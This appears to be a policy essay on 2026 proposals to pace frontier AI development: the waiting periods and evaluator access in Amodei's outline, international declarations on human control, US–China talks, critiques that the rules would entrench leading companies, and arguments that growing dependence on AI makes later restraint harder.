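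In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter does not commit anyone to slowing down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, agree that AI is making rapid progress towards doing AI research by itself, but are less sure how dangerous this is. They recommend that governments set thresholds for severe risk now. If AI crossed one, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

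Amodei proposed his own plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that slowing AI would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, cooperation among companies in democracies, and eventually an agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* adds that governments may need to exempt this cooperation among companies from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back.

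His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives its main terms:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators inside the companies would have access like that of employees.
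- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period comes closest to withholding a position of power. It temporarily keeps the model out of work that shapes every later model, without making it less capable. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day waiting period on itself, with an exception for safety research. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which would use up half of a three-month lead.

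Amodei's outline is not yet a bill, and its critics doubt it would do enough. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the delay, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. These are serious weaknesses if the aim is to reassure rivals. Evaluators could help, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have given them less access than promised in order to protect their intellectual property.

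Six AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The same month, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

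The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal rules. Congress has not passed it. Even if it did, the Act couldn't stop a laboratory in China. Much would therefore depend on whether China wanted to race or was mainly afraid of losing.

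### Declarations by governments

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They want companies to accept compulsory testing before releasing models, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when AI crosses certain thresholds.

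The call isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The organisers deliberately didn't ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He would rather see existing laws enforced, with prison sentences or fines of billions for offenders (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

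On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents. So far this is only a proposal. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a more useful place to negotiate than a group with neither, but also makes agreement harder.

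At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xi said that AI should stay "always under human control". Two days before the summit, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI" (The Korea Times, *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026). After the summit, he said he wouldn't slow American AI or share more with China, because the United States was so far ahead.

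Trump's reasoning is nearly the opposite of that in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a large lead allows an actor to be careful. But Xi's promise requires China to give up little. It includes no way for other countries to check who makes decisions in the Chinese army or government, and the country that is behind usually has the most to gain if the leader slows down.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

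Some critics think the companies proposing these rules would benefit most from them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with many lawyers could cope with the rules, so today's leading companies would write them and then shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce the rules.

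The objection is strong when costs are fixed. If every developer had to spend £20 million on audits, a company with £50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while one with £100 million would spend 20%. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models would spare most small companies, but a newcomer would have to pay for audits as soon as it caught up.

This argument is weaker against a waiting period, because a rule that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows whoever is in front and gives the others time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says companies should stay liable for harm even if they have followed the rules, so the law would give Anthropic little protection.

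Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a better reason for suspicion. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said that the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If Anthropic works hard to pass the law that Amodei describes, this objection will be much weaker. The concern about officials would remain, and it is a good reason to let courts review their decisions and to publish the thresholds in advance.

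### Dependence makes later restraint harder

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that if governments wait to restrain AI until it is clearly dangerous, they may no longer be able to. As the economy, armies and private life come to rely on AI, the immediate harm from restraining it grows and becomes easier to see than the danger. Investors will also have put huge sums into data centres on the assumption that AI keeps improving, and many people may oppose restrictions on AI assistants or companions they like.

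Barnett argues, without measurements, that this kind of dependence is difficult to reverse. He acknowledges that job losses and misuse could push public opinion the other way. Germany's exit from nuclear power suggests that dependence can delay restraint without ruling it out. Germany got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power when its government agreed to give it up in 2000, and it closed its last reactors in 2023, after governments had reversed the policy twice. But Germany could use coal, gas and wind instead, whereas a ministry can't quickly replace experienced staff who have retired.

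He would limit the training of new models but let people keep using existing ones that aren't catastrophically dangerous. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so inspectors can detect training much more easily than use. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Letting people keep the AI they already use would also make restraint far more popular.

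But that compromise has a serious gap for positions of power. An AI already running a ministry would stay in charge of it, because the limit would apply only to its successors.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends cheap preparations now, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. The UN's scientific panel on AI similarly warned in its first report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments could also prepare for AI in office by requiring any ministry that appoints an AI to keep enough trained staff to replace it. That would cost money every year, but a country could do it without waiting for its rivals and would lose very little speed.
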